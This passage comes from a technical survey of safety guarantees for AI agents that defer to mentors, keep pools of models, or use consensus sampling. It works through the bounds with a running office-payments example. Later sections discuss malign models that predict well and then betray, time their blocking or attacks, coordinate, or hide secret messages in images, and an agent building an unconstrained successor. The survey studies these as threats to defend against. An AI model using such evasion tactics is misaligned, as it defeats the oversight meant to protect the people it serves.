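4. If there is such a case, it takes the action without asking.

The agent compares the current case only with past cases in which the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the agent is about to approve a payment of $9,900. Its mentor has refused a payment of $9,905 and has never approved one above $5,000. Although the refused payment was almost the same size, the agent still asks because the mentor has never approved a similar one.

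Asking the mentor in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. When the agent acts alone, it does what the mentor did in a case at most r away, so by local generalization its payoff is at most L · r below the mentor's. This bound holds in every round, even if the weights are completely wrong.

The agent uses Hedge to limit its mistakes, but it updates the weights only after spot checks, so it makes more mistakes than it would if it saw every answer. Plaut and colleagues use a version of Hedge whose expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best of the K rules on the list by at most (ln K)/p². They set p to 1/√(T · rⁿ), so for a class of dimension d, the expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of d · T · rⁿ, up to logarithms and a factor of 1/σ for smooth inputs.

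Multiplying the two bounds gives a total regret on the order of

d · L · T · rⁿ⁺¹.

A smaller r reduces both the number of mistakes and the harm from each, but the agent then has to ask more often.

If we set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms, an agent whose input is a single number makes around 100 mistakes in a million rounds with a suitable r of 0.0001. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the regret, so the total is at most about 0.01. The agent makes about 100,000 spot checks and asks about another 10,000 cases because they look unfamiliar. Most of its queries are therefore spot checks, which limit the number of mistakes and don't depend on whether a situation is unfamiliar.

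The proof counts unfamiliar cases separately depending on whether the agent proposes the right action. The mistake bound already limits the number of wrong proposals. When the proposals are right, any two unfamiliar cases with the same action are more than r apart, so only about 1/rⁿ of them fit into the range of inputs. This spacing argument does not cover wrong proposals, because the agent may ask about two almost identical payments if it proposes the wrong action for both.

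### The cost of describing a situation in detail

With the value of r that Plaut and colleagues choose, T^(−2/(2n+1)), the expected regret is on the order of

T^(−1/(2n+1))

and the expected number of queries on the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

both up to logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. So as T grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a query approach zero. The table shows how long the run has to be, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

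| Numbers in the input (n) | Rounds for a regret of 0.1 | Rounds for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 5 | 10¹¹ | 10²² |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² |

In these formulas, the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor is the square root of the regret, whatever n is. The agent asks in about 32% of rounds when the regret is 0.1 and in 10% when the regret is 0.01.

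Ten numbers are very few to describe a customer, a payment and the state of a database. Yet an agent that made a billion decisions per second would need about 32,000 years to complete 10²¹ rounds, and it would ask its mentor in nearly a third of them. If we keep the factor of log T in the regret bound, the number of rounds rises to about 10⁶⁷. A real agent might do much better than these upper limits, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale.

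The agent has to cover the space of possible inputs with examples. Halving r doubles the number of examples it needs if each input is one number, but multiplies it by 1,024 if each input is ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues (2025) suggest that a collection of past cases could help, because the agent would no longer have to get every example by asking the mentor.

The agent also has to know T in advance. If the mentor is never wrong, regret can't fall during a run, because no later decision cancels a risk the agent has already taken. Total regret therefore approaches zero as T grows only if the agent is more careful from the start of a longer run. If T is unknown, the agent can double its guess whenever a period runs out, as with Hedge, but the risk from earlier periods remains in the total. With one number per input and a first period of a million rounds, the regret bounds for all the periods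 add up to about 0.05 however long the agent runs, which is still a useful limit but no longer approaches zero.

### A spending limit with an adversary

For a single spending limit, the guarantee is much more practical. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues give a method for inputs that are a single number, and it works even if an adversary picks every payment. The mentor approves every payment up to some limit, which can be any amount, including fractions of a cent. If the agent never asks the mentor, an adversary can make it wrong every day on this pool of possible limits.

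Suppose again that amounts run from 0 to 1 and that L is 1. For a million rounds, the agent can divide the range into 10,000 buckets. It asks the mentor about the first payment in each bucket and copies the answer for later ones. After 100 payments in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in any half that contains no earlier query.

The agent can go wrong only in the bucket that contains the mentor's limit. Up to 100 payments in it may each add 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.01. After the split, the bucket that contains the limit is half as wide, so the next 100 payments add at most 0.005, the 100 after that at most 0.0025, and so on. The total risk stays below 0.02.

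If the mentor is flawless, the agent has at least a 98% chance of surviving all million rounds. It asks at most 50,000 times, or in 5% of rounds. But this assumes that approving a payment just above the limit is only slightly dangerous. If every payment above the limit were fatal, a single wrong approval would ruin the office.

More generally, Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when the adversary picks every input.

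### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. People who use an agent in an office also want it to do useful work, and one decision there can affect every later decision. The 2025 paper covers such environments, including ones with situations the agent can never leave. Each of the three steps in its proof turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder problem.

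Any learner that has a mistake bound when it sees every correct answer can instead ask for answers only in randomly chosen rounds and ignore the other rounds. If it asks in 1% of rounds, it detects only about one in 100 of its mistakes, so its expected number of mistakes can be 100 times as high. For halving with 1,024 experts, the bound rises from ten mistakes to 1,000 expected mistakes.

**Avoiding catastrophe.** This step adds the check for similar cases from the 2024 algorithm. The total risk is still at most the number of mistakes times L · r, but the agent no longer has to use Hedge and can use any learner from the previous step. With the settings in the 2025 paper, the regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of queries is on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For inputs of one number (n = 1) and a million rounds, the regret is about 0.03 instead of 0.01, but the agent makes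 about 32,000 queries instead of 100,000.

The same agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on them. The bound from the previous step therefore holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, and the proof can choose the payoffs afterward. Plaut and colleagues choose them to represent the chances of moving from one situation to another.

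Let R be the agent's regret in the previous step, measured as the sum of the differences in payoff. At any time, the agent's chance of being in any given set of situations is then at most R below the mentor's. If the reward per round is between 0 and 1, being in worse situations costs the agent at most R per round, or T · R in total. Choosing worse actions in those situations costs at most another R. The agent therefore falls behind the mentor by at most

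(T + 1) · R.

With R = 0.01 and a million rounds, the agent earns at most about 10,000 less than the mentor, out of a possible million. If the mentor chose Heaven in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that went to Hell on the first day would fall behind by nearly a million. Its chance of doing so is therefore at most about 1%. This agent wouldn't take even that risk, because its records are empty on the first day and it would ask the mentor.

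The step requires a version of local generalization for what happens next, in which copying the mentor's action from a similar situation leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next situation. Plaut and colleagues note that earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them.

The total shortfall in reward grows on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so only the average per round approaches zero. With ten numbers per input, both the average shortfall and the share of rounds with a query fall to 10% after about 10²² rounds. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012 in environments where every error is recoverable. Irreversible errors therefore don't worsen the exponent, as long as the agent can ask a mentor.

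### What the agent takes over from its mentor

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the head of operations has a one in 10,000 chance of making a fatal decision each day, an agent with zero regret is just as likely to ruin the office. Asking more often doesn't help, because the agent then copies the same mentor in more rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether" if there isn't one.

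The mentor's rule also has to stay the same. If new regulations take effect in July, the head of operations may refuse payments that were fine in June, but the agent's records still contain the old approvals. Adding the date to the input would let the rule change over time, but the agent would then have one more input dimension to cover. A mentor whose answer to the same question depends on their mood doesn't fit the model.

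Measuring similarity may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. A request to delete one record and a request to delete a whole table can differ by a single word. If the agent measures distance by wording, it will find a similar past case and delete the table without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. They set aside the alternative of having the agent keep probabilities for different models of the world, which often takes too much computation.

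The paper's own method also requires a lot of computation, because the agent may have to update every rule on its list after a spot check. For smooth inputs of one number each and a million rounds, the paper's upper limit on the length of the list is about 410,000 rules for a class of VC dimension 1 and about 10⁵⁶ for a class of VC dimension 10.

### When there is nobody to ask

An office may have more agents than its staff can supervise. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works well on one typical input and that the policy's reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less typical. It learns how good the policy is only by using it.

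Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unusual inputs are common enough. This applies to many standard algorithms, because they begin by trying every option once. But if all the inputs are very far from the typical one, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works there, and no method can guarantee that the average regret approaches zero.

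The algorithm abstains whenever the input is more than ln T from the typical input, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and keeps using the policy in each cube until it finds from the results that the policy does harm there. For a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a bad decision loses roughly 14 at most, which the agent can recover over the rest of the run.

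If all inputs come from the same fixed source, the average regret approaches zero. With n numbers per input, the main term of the bound on average regret after T rounds scales as T^(−1/(n+2)) (ln T)ⁿ⁺¹. For ten numbers, the power of T falls to 0.1 after 10¹² rounds, but the logarithmic factor is then about 10¹⁶, so the bound has no practical value.

Abstaining also has to be safe, which it isn't if, for example, an insurance premium is due on the last day before the policy lapses. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreversible in every run, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. Describing an agent that could delete the only copy of the customer records would require a different model, with situations the agent can never leave.

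## Agents that keep a pool of models of their mentor or world

The agents that asked a mentor in unfamiliar situations had to measure how similar two situations are. An agent can avoid this by keeping a pool of models that each predict what its mentor would do, and asking the mentor when the models disagree. These models are the experts, and each starts with its prior probability as its weight. "One expert is perfect" then means that the true model of the mentor has a positive weight. Some agents keep models of the world instead, in which case the true model of the world needs a positive weight.

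### A mentor who isn't consistent

Suppose the head of operations approves about 70% of borderline refunds, going by feel. A model that puts the figure at 60% is wrong, but no single answer can refute it, so the agent can't simply eliminate models. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator for mentors like this. Each model in its pool assigns a probability to every action in every situation.

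1. When the mentor acts, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. The agent ranks the models by weight. A model is a top model if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The designers choose α, which is a very small number.
3. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it.
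4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the agent asks the mentor, who picks the action.

For a borderline refund and three top models, this could look as follows.

| | Approve | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | |
| Model 3 | 90% | 10% | |
| Agent | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If every model were always certain of one action, this would be the unanimity rule.

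As long as the true model is among the top models, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. For example, if the mentor would never delete the last backup, the true model assigns that action a probability of zero, so the agent never does it on its own, whatever the other models predict.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. This is because the inverse of the true model's weight never rises on average as answers come in. The inverse starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until then, the true model has a weight of at least α, which is enough to make it a top model. With 1,024 equally weighted models and α set to a hundredth of w, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever doing something its mentor would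 never do. This limit holds in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory on imitation assumed restarts, which for a driving agent would mean getting a new car after every crash.

The guarantee is much weaker for things the mentor rarely does. If Model 1 in the table is true, the agent's refunds end in approval 60% + 30% × 70% = 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the mentor. In general, if the agent asks with probability q, an action's total probability is at most (1 + q) times its probability under the mentor. These factors multiply from day to day, so an unlikely chain of events can become much more likely.

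Cohen and colleagues prove that as an event's probability under the mentor approaches zero, so does its probability under the agent, provided the true model stays among the top-ranked models and the world reacts to the agent and the mentor in the same way. But the agent's probability may fall extremely slowly. With the 1,024 models above, two actions and 10,000 days, their formula gives an upper bound below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about one in 10 to the power 750 million.

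### How often the imitator asks

The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking on a given day and A the number of actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all days is at most

(A/α³) · (24/w + 12).

Over T days, the expected number of queries therefore grows no faster than T^(2/3), but the constant is enormous. With the 1,024 models, the agent could ask every day for about 5 × 10¹⁹ days without exceeding the limit, whereas under the unanimity rule it would ask at most 1,023 times if the mentor is consistent. Since α must shrink along with w, doubling the pool multiplies the limit by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

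Their toy example needed far fewer queries than the theorem allows. A mentor recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, choosing four yes-or-no features each time, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits once the recommendations clearly stop fitting. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator queried the mentor 487 times on average and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries.

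The designers also need a rough idea of w to choose α, and there is no general way to get one. If they set α too high, the true model may drop out of the pool. If they set it too low, too many models stay in the pool and the agent keeps asking the mentor.

### A million models, a million decisions

Michael Cohen (2021) presented the imitator on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, before the journal version appeared. The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model that performs well but has aims of its own. For example, a malign model of the head of operations might predict every payment correctly for years and then predict a transfer of the company's savings to a stranger. An agent that trusted this one model would make the transfer.

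In the comments, Paul Christiano described a hard case with N models, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On every decision, N − 1 models give the same answer and one differs. On one decision, which the agent can't identify in advance, the true model is the one that differs, and all the others recommend the same catastrophic action. On the rest, the one that differs is a bad model that rules out a harmless action. The agent can't tell these cases apart from the models' answers, so it has to ask.

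Cohen accepted the conclusion but pointed out that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, since the agent rules out some models along the way. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, as in the N − 1 bound for the unanimity rule, rather than log₂(1/w), which bounds the mistakes of a halving agent with unequal starting weights. With about a million equally likely models (2²⁰), the agent may need a million queries, while log₂(1/w) is 20. Christiano thinks the true model of a real person probably has a prior below 2^(−10¹⁴).

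Cohen replied that it seems "pretty preposterous" for wrong models to dissent one at a time in the real world. Most would fail on ordinary questions, many of them at once. For example, he expected at least half of the models with more weight than the true one to get the paragraph he was writing wrong. So the first queries should shrink the pool quickly. Eventually only capable models remain, and the number of queries then depends on how much weight the malign ones have compared with the true one.

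### A vote with a safety margin

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that uses this comparison directly. It assumes yes-or-no questions and models that are always certain of their answers. Let ε be the maximum total prior weight of the malign models, and δ the minimum prior weight of the true model.

1. At the start, the agent drops every model with a weight below δ.
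2. For each question, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining models on each side.
3. If one side leads by more than ε, or if all the models agree, it gives that answer.
4. Otherwise, it asks and drops every model that was wrong.

If one side leads the vote by more than ε, it would still win without the malign models, even if all of them had voted for it.

To count the queries, let P be the total weight of the remaining models. The agent asks only if the two sides differ by at most ε, so whichever side turns out to be right has a weight of at most (P + ε)/2. The excess of P over ε therefore at least halves with each query. This phase takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, until the total is close to ε. From then on a query may remove only one model, but each model has a weight of at least δ, so there can't be many more than ε/δ left. The total is roughly

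log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Suppose δ is 2⁻²⁰ and ε is 2⁻¹⁰, so malign models have at most about a thousandth of the weight. After 20 queries, P is below ε + δ, and at most 1,024 models remain. The agent can then make at most 1,023 more queries before only one model is left. The total is at most 1,043 queries, compared with 1,048,575 under the unanimity rule.

The saving depends heavily on ε. With the same δ, the limit is 51 queries if ε is 2⁻¹⁵ and 32,787 if ε is 2⁻⁵. Christiano's hard case doesn't contradict these limits, because it puts nearly all the weight on models that recommend a catastrophe, which Kosoy's assumption excludes.

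### Honest errors

The margin protects the agent only from malign models. Suppose benign models with 60% of the weight wrongly predict that the head of operations would approve a deletion, and the true model is among the other 40%. The lead is 20 percentage points, far more than ε, so the agent deletes the records without asking. If it sees outcomes only when it asks, it won't learn that it was wrong, so it can repeat the mistake.

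Kosoy assumes that any agent is safe if it predicts with a set of models that contains no malign ones. Kosoy finds this plausible but would like a formal justification. The unanimity rule needs no such assumption, so much of the drop from a million queries to a thousand comes from giving up protection against errors by models that aren't malign.

Kosoy also raised a related problem in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Actions taken from different harmless models can be dangerous in sequence. For example, in one model, the office's head of operations keeps the old backups and never makes new ones. In another, the head of operations makes new backups on Monday and deletes the old ones on Tuesday. Either routine is safe, but an agent that follows the first model on Monday and the second on Tuesday ends up with no backups.

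### How much weight malign models could have

Christiano agreed that the margin vote settles the number of queries for a consistent mentor, but he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. An agent that asked a billion questions per second would need about 40 trillion years to ask 2¹⁰⁰ questions. He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to write down, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than a malign one. A prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit would then favor the malign model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

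Cohen expected the difference to go the other way, because a malign model has to predict what the mentor would do and also decide when to betray the agent. The part that predicts the mentor could be a model by itself, and it should be simpler than the whole. Christiano objected that a part isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. The short program might be a malign model that builds an accurate model of the mentor as one of its steps.

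Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, considers this the core of the problem. If someone could show that malign models are always more complex than harmless ones, an agent could use the simplest model that fits, and the inner alignment problem would be solved. Nobody knows how to show this. Demski adds that a description of a world full of people already includes goals and planning, so including them may add almost no complexity to a malign model.

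The problem is harder when the mentor is inconsistent, because a malign model could shift a probability slightly instead of giving a plainly wrong answer. Christiano expects the number of queries to grow with (ε/δ)² in this case. In the example with 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰, that is again about a million queries.

### When malign models pick their moment

Demski calls rules that require agreement among the leading models the "consensus algorithm". If at least one of those models is harmless and at least as accurate as the others, a malign model can only agree with it or block the answer, which makes the agent ask for help. Blocking gives the malign model some control over when the agent asks. It could, for instance, make a self-driving car call for help in the middle of an evasive maneuver, when a person has no time to take over.

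Cohen answered that a malign model can cause only one badly timed question, because the mentor's reply shows that the model's prediction was wrong. This is true of models that make definite predictions, but it doesn't help much if the first badly timed question causes a crash.

Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about whether malign models would spread out their attacks. Spreading them out would use up the mentor's time, and once the mentor stopped answering, any malign models still in the pool could act unchecked. Cohen argued that few models would attack early, because an early attacker would be caught and only the others would benefit. Christiano thought competent models would avoid the obvious moments anyway, because the agent is most likely to query the mentor then. He argued that if the mentor can answer only a billion questions and there are a billion competent malign models, the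 damage will be at least as great as an attack at the billionth-best opportunity would cause. Cohen replied that the agent decides whether to query the mentor only after seeing the models' predictions, so any dissenting model triggers a query.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that malign models could instead cooperate by copying the true model perfectly until it dropped out of the top models, and then all attack together. But the true model stays among the top models with probability at least 1 − α/w, however the others behave, so a low enough α makes this plan very unlikely to succeed.

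Asking could also be dangerous. Kosoy's rule assumes that replacing a safe answer with a question never makes things worse, but Kosoy says this assumption "can and should be questioned". Christiano worries that many well-behaved systems could stop at the same time. If thousands of offices used agents with similar models, unusual activity in the financial markets one morning might make all the agents wait for people who had moved on to other work.

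All these rules require running many models instead of one. Christiano estimated that this could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by ε/δ. Demski suggests training a neural network 100 times from different starting points and comparing the results, but there is no guarantee that at least one of the 100 is harmless. Hubinger thinks most of the danger comes from the ways that neural network training differs from ideal updating of probabilities, which the theorems don't cover.

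### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, fill the pool with models of the world instead of the mentor. Their agent plans to maximize its expected reward and can turn to several mentors. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, for some large L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything new could raise its reward only a little but lower it a lot.

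A mentor takes over in two cases:

- **The outlook is bad.** If even the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
- **At random.** In step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while. These periods get longer as the run goes on, and they show the agent what the mentors can achieve.

The first case is rare in the long run. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now, the expected number of such steps is at most

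(L/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and a true world that takes a million bits to describe, this is about seven billion steps. That is a lot, but any limit proportional to 1/w would be at least 2 to the power of one million. Random takeovers use up at most on the order of T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps, so overall the agent relies on its mentors less and less.

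The main safety result is that the agent never causes a simple event that hasn't happened before, unless a mentor causes it first. An event is simple if a short program can recognize it from the record of what has happened. Deleting the last copy of the customer records might be an example.

To see why, consider a world that behaves exactly like the real one until the last copy disappears and then gives a reward of −L forever. Its description is only slightly longer than that of the real world, because it just adds the short program that recognizes the event. The agent can't have any evidence against this world before the event happens. Suppose the agent gives such worlds a combined probability of 1/1,000 and L is 2,000. The expected value after deleting the last copy is then at most

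0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1.001.

The agent acts on its own only if its best option is worth more than −1, so it never chooses this deletion. If a mentor deletes the last copy and no disaster follows, the agent may later do the same, although it needs more precedents when L is larger.

Leike and Hutter used a similar belief in hell to show how a badly chosen prior could paralyze AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen use it to keep an agent safe, and the agent's mentors provide the experience that a paralyzed agent would never get.

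They also prove that the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Ignoring constants, the exceptions make up about 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. The best mentor can differ from one situation to the next, so the agent might be compared with an accountant on payments and an engineer on databases.

This comparison starts from whatever state the agent is in, so low regret doesn't protect it from irreversible errors, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any such protection has to come from the result about unprecedented events.

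That protection requires a larger L for events that are harder to describe. If the shortest program that recognizes an event has K bits, L must be at least 2 to the power of K plus an unknown constant. The limit on the number of takeovers grows in proportion to L. For a 100-bit event, even with a constant of zero, the limit rises from seven billion to about 9 × 10³⁶.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything valuable that its mentors couldn't. The mentors must be safe even in situations the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

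### When nobody reveals the outcome

Sometimes nobody can check an answer, even afterward. For example, an AI model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture so well that no inspection would find it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for such cases that uses neither a mentor nor feedback. It uses k models, at least s of which are safe, and doesn't require knowing which.

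The method picks one of k models at random and has it produce an output. It then looks up how likely each of the k models was to produce that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe and would write a certain letter with probabilities of 2% and 4%, while the third would write it with a probability of 60%. The two lowest probabilities average 3% and all three average 22%, so the method accepts the letter about 14% of the time. If the safe models would each write a letter with a probability of one in a million and the third with a probability of 40%, the method accepts it about once in 133,000 times.

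In each round, the chance of producing and accepting a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the safe models. The chance of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

For this bound alone, one safe model is enough. With s = 1, the method's probability of producing an output in a given round is the lowest that any model gives it, as with the imitator's actions. But a single bad model can block every answer by giving all sensible outputs a probability of zero. To guarantee that the method usually answers, Kalai and colleagues assume that most of the models are safe and that the safe models overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to some of the same outputs. With two safe models out of three, the second-lowest probability for an output is never below the lower of the two safe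 ones, whatever probability the third model gives it.

If the two safe models overlap by 20%, the probability that the method gives no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50. With 50 rounds and safe models that each have a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of an unsafe output is at most one in 20,000 per request. Over 10,000 requests, the expected number of unsafe outputs is at most 0.5. This bound grows with every request because the method, unlike halving, never identifies which models to remove.

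Overlap is easy to get for yes-or-no questions, where it is the same as agreement, but it can be tiny for long texts because two harmless models rarely produce the same words. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures for 30 prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number. Picking a source at random would leak a number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never leaked one, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. They describe this as a sanity check, since their bad source did not try to imitate the others' probabilities.

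*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method too often refuses to answer, and that unsafe models can weaken it by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. It proposes a version that always answers. If every round fails, this version chooses one of the rejected outputs, favoring those that came closest to acceptance. The proof still requires a majority of the models to be safe, and its stated bound allows no more rounds than there are models. With three models that overlap as above, and so at most three rounds, the final choice could decide up to 73% of requests, and the proof gives no useful limit on how often that choice is unsafe. This may be acceptable for a routine letter, but refusing to answer is better if the request is to delete the customer records.
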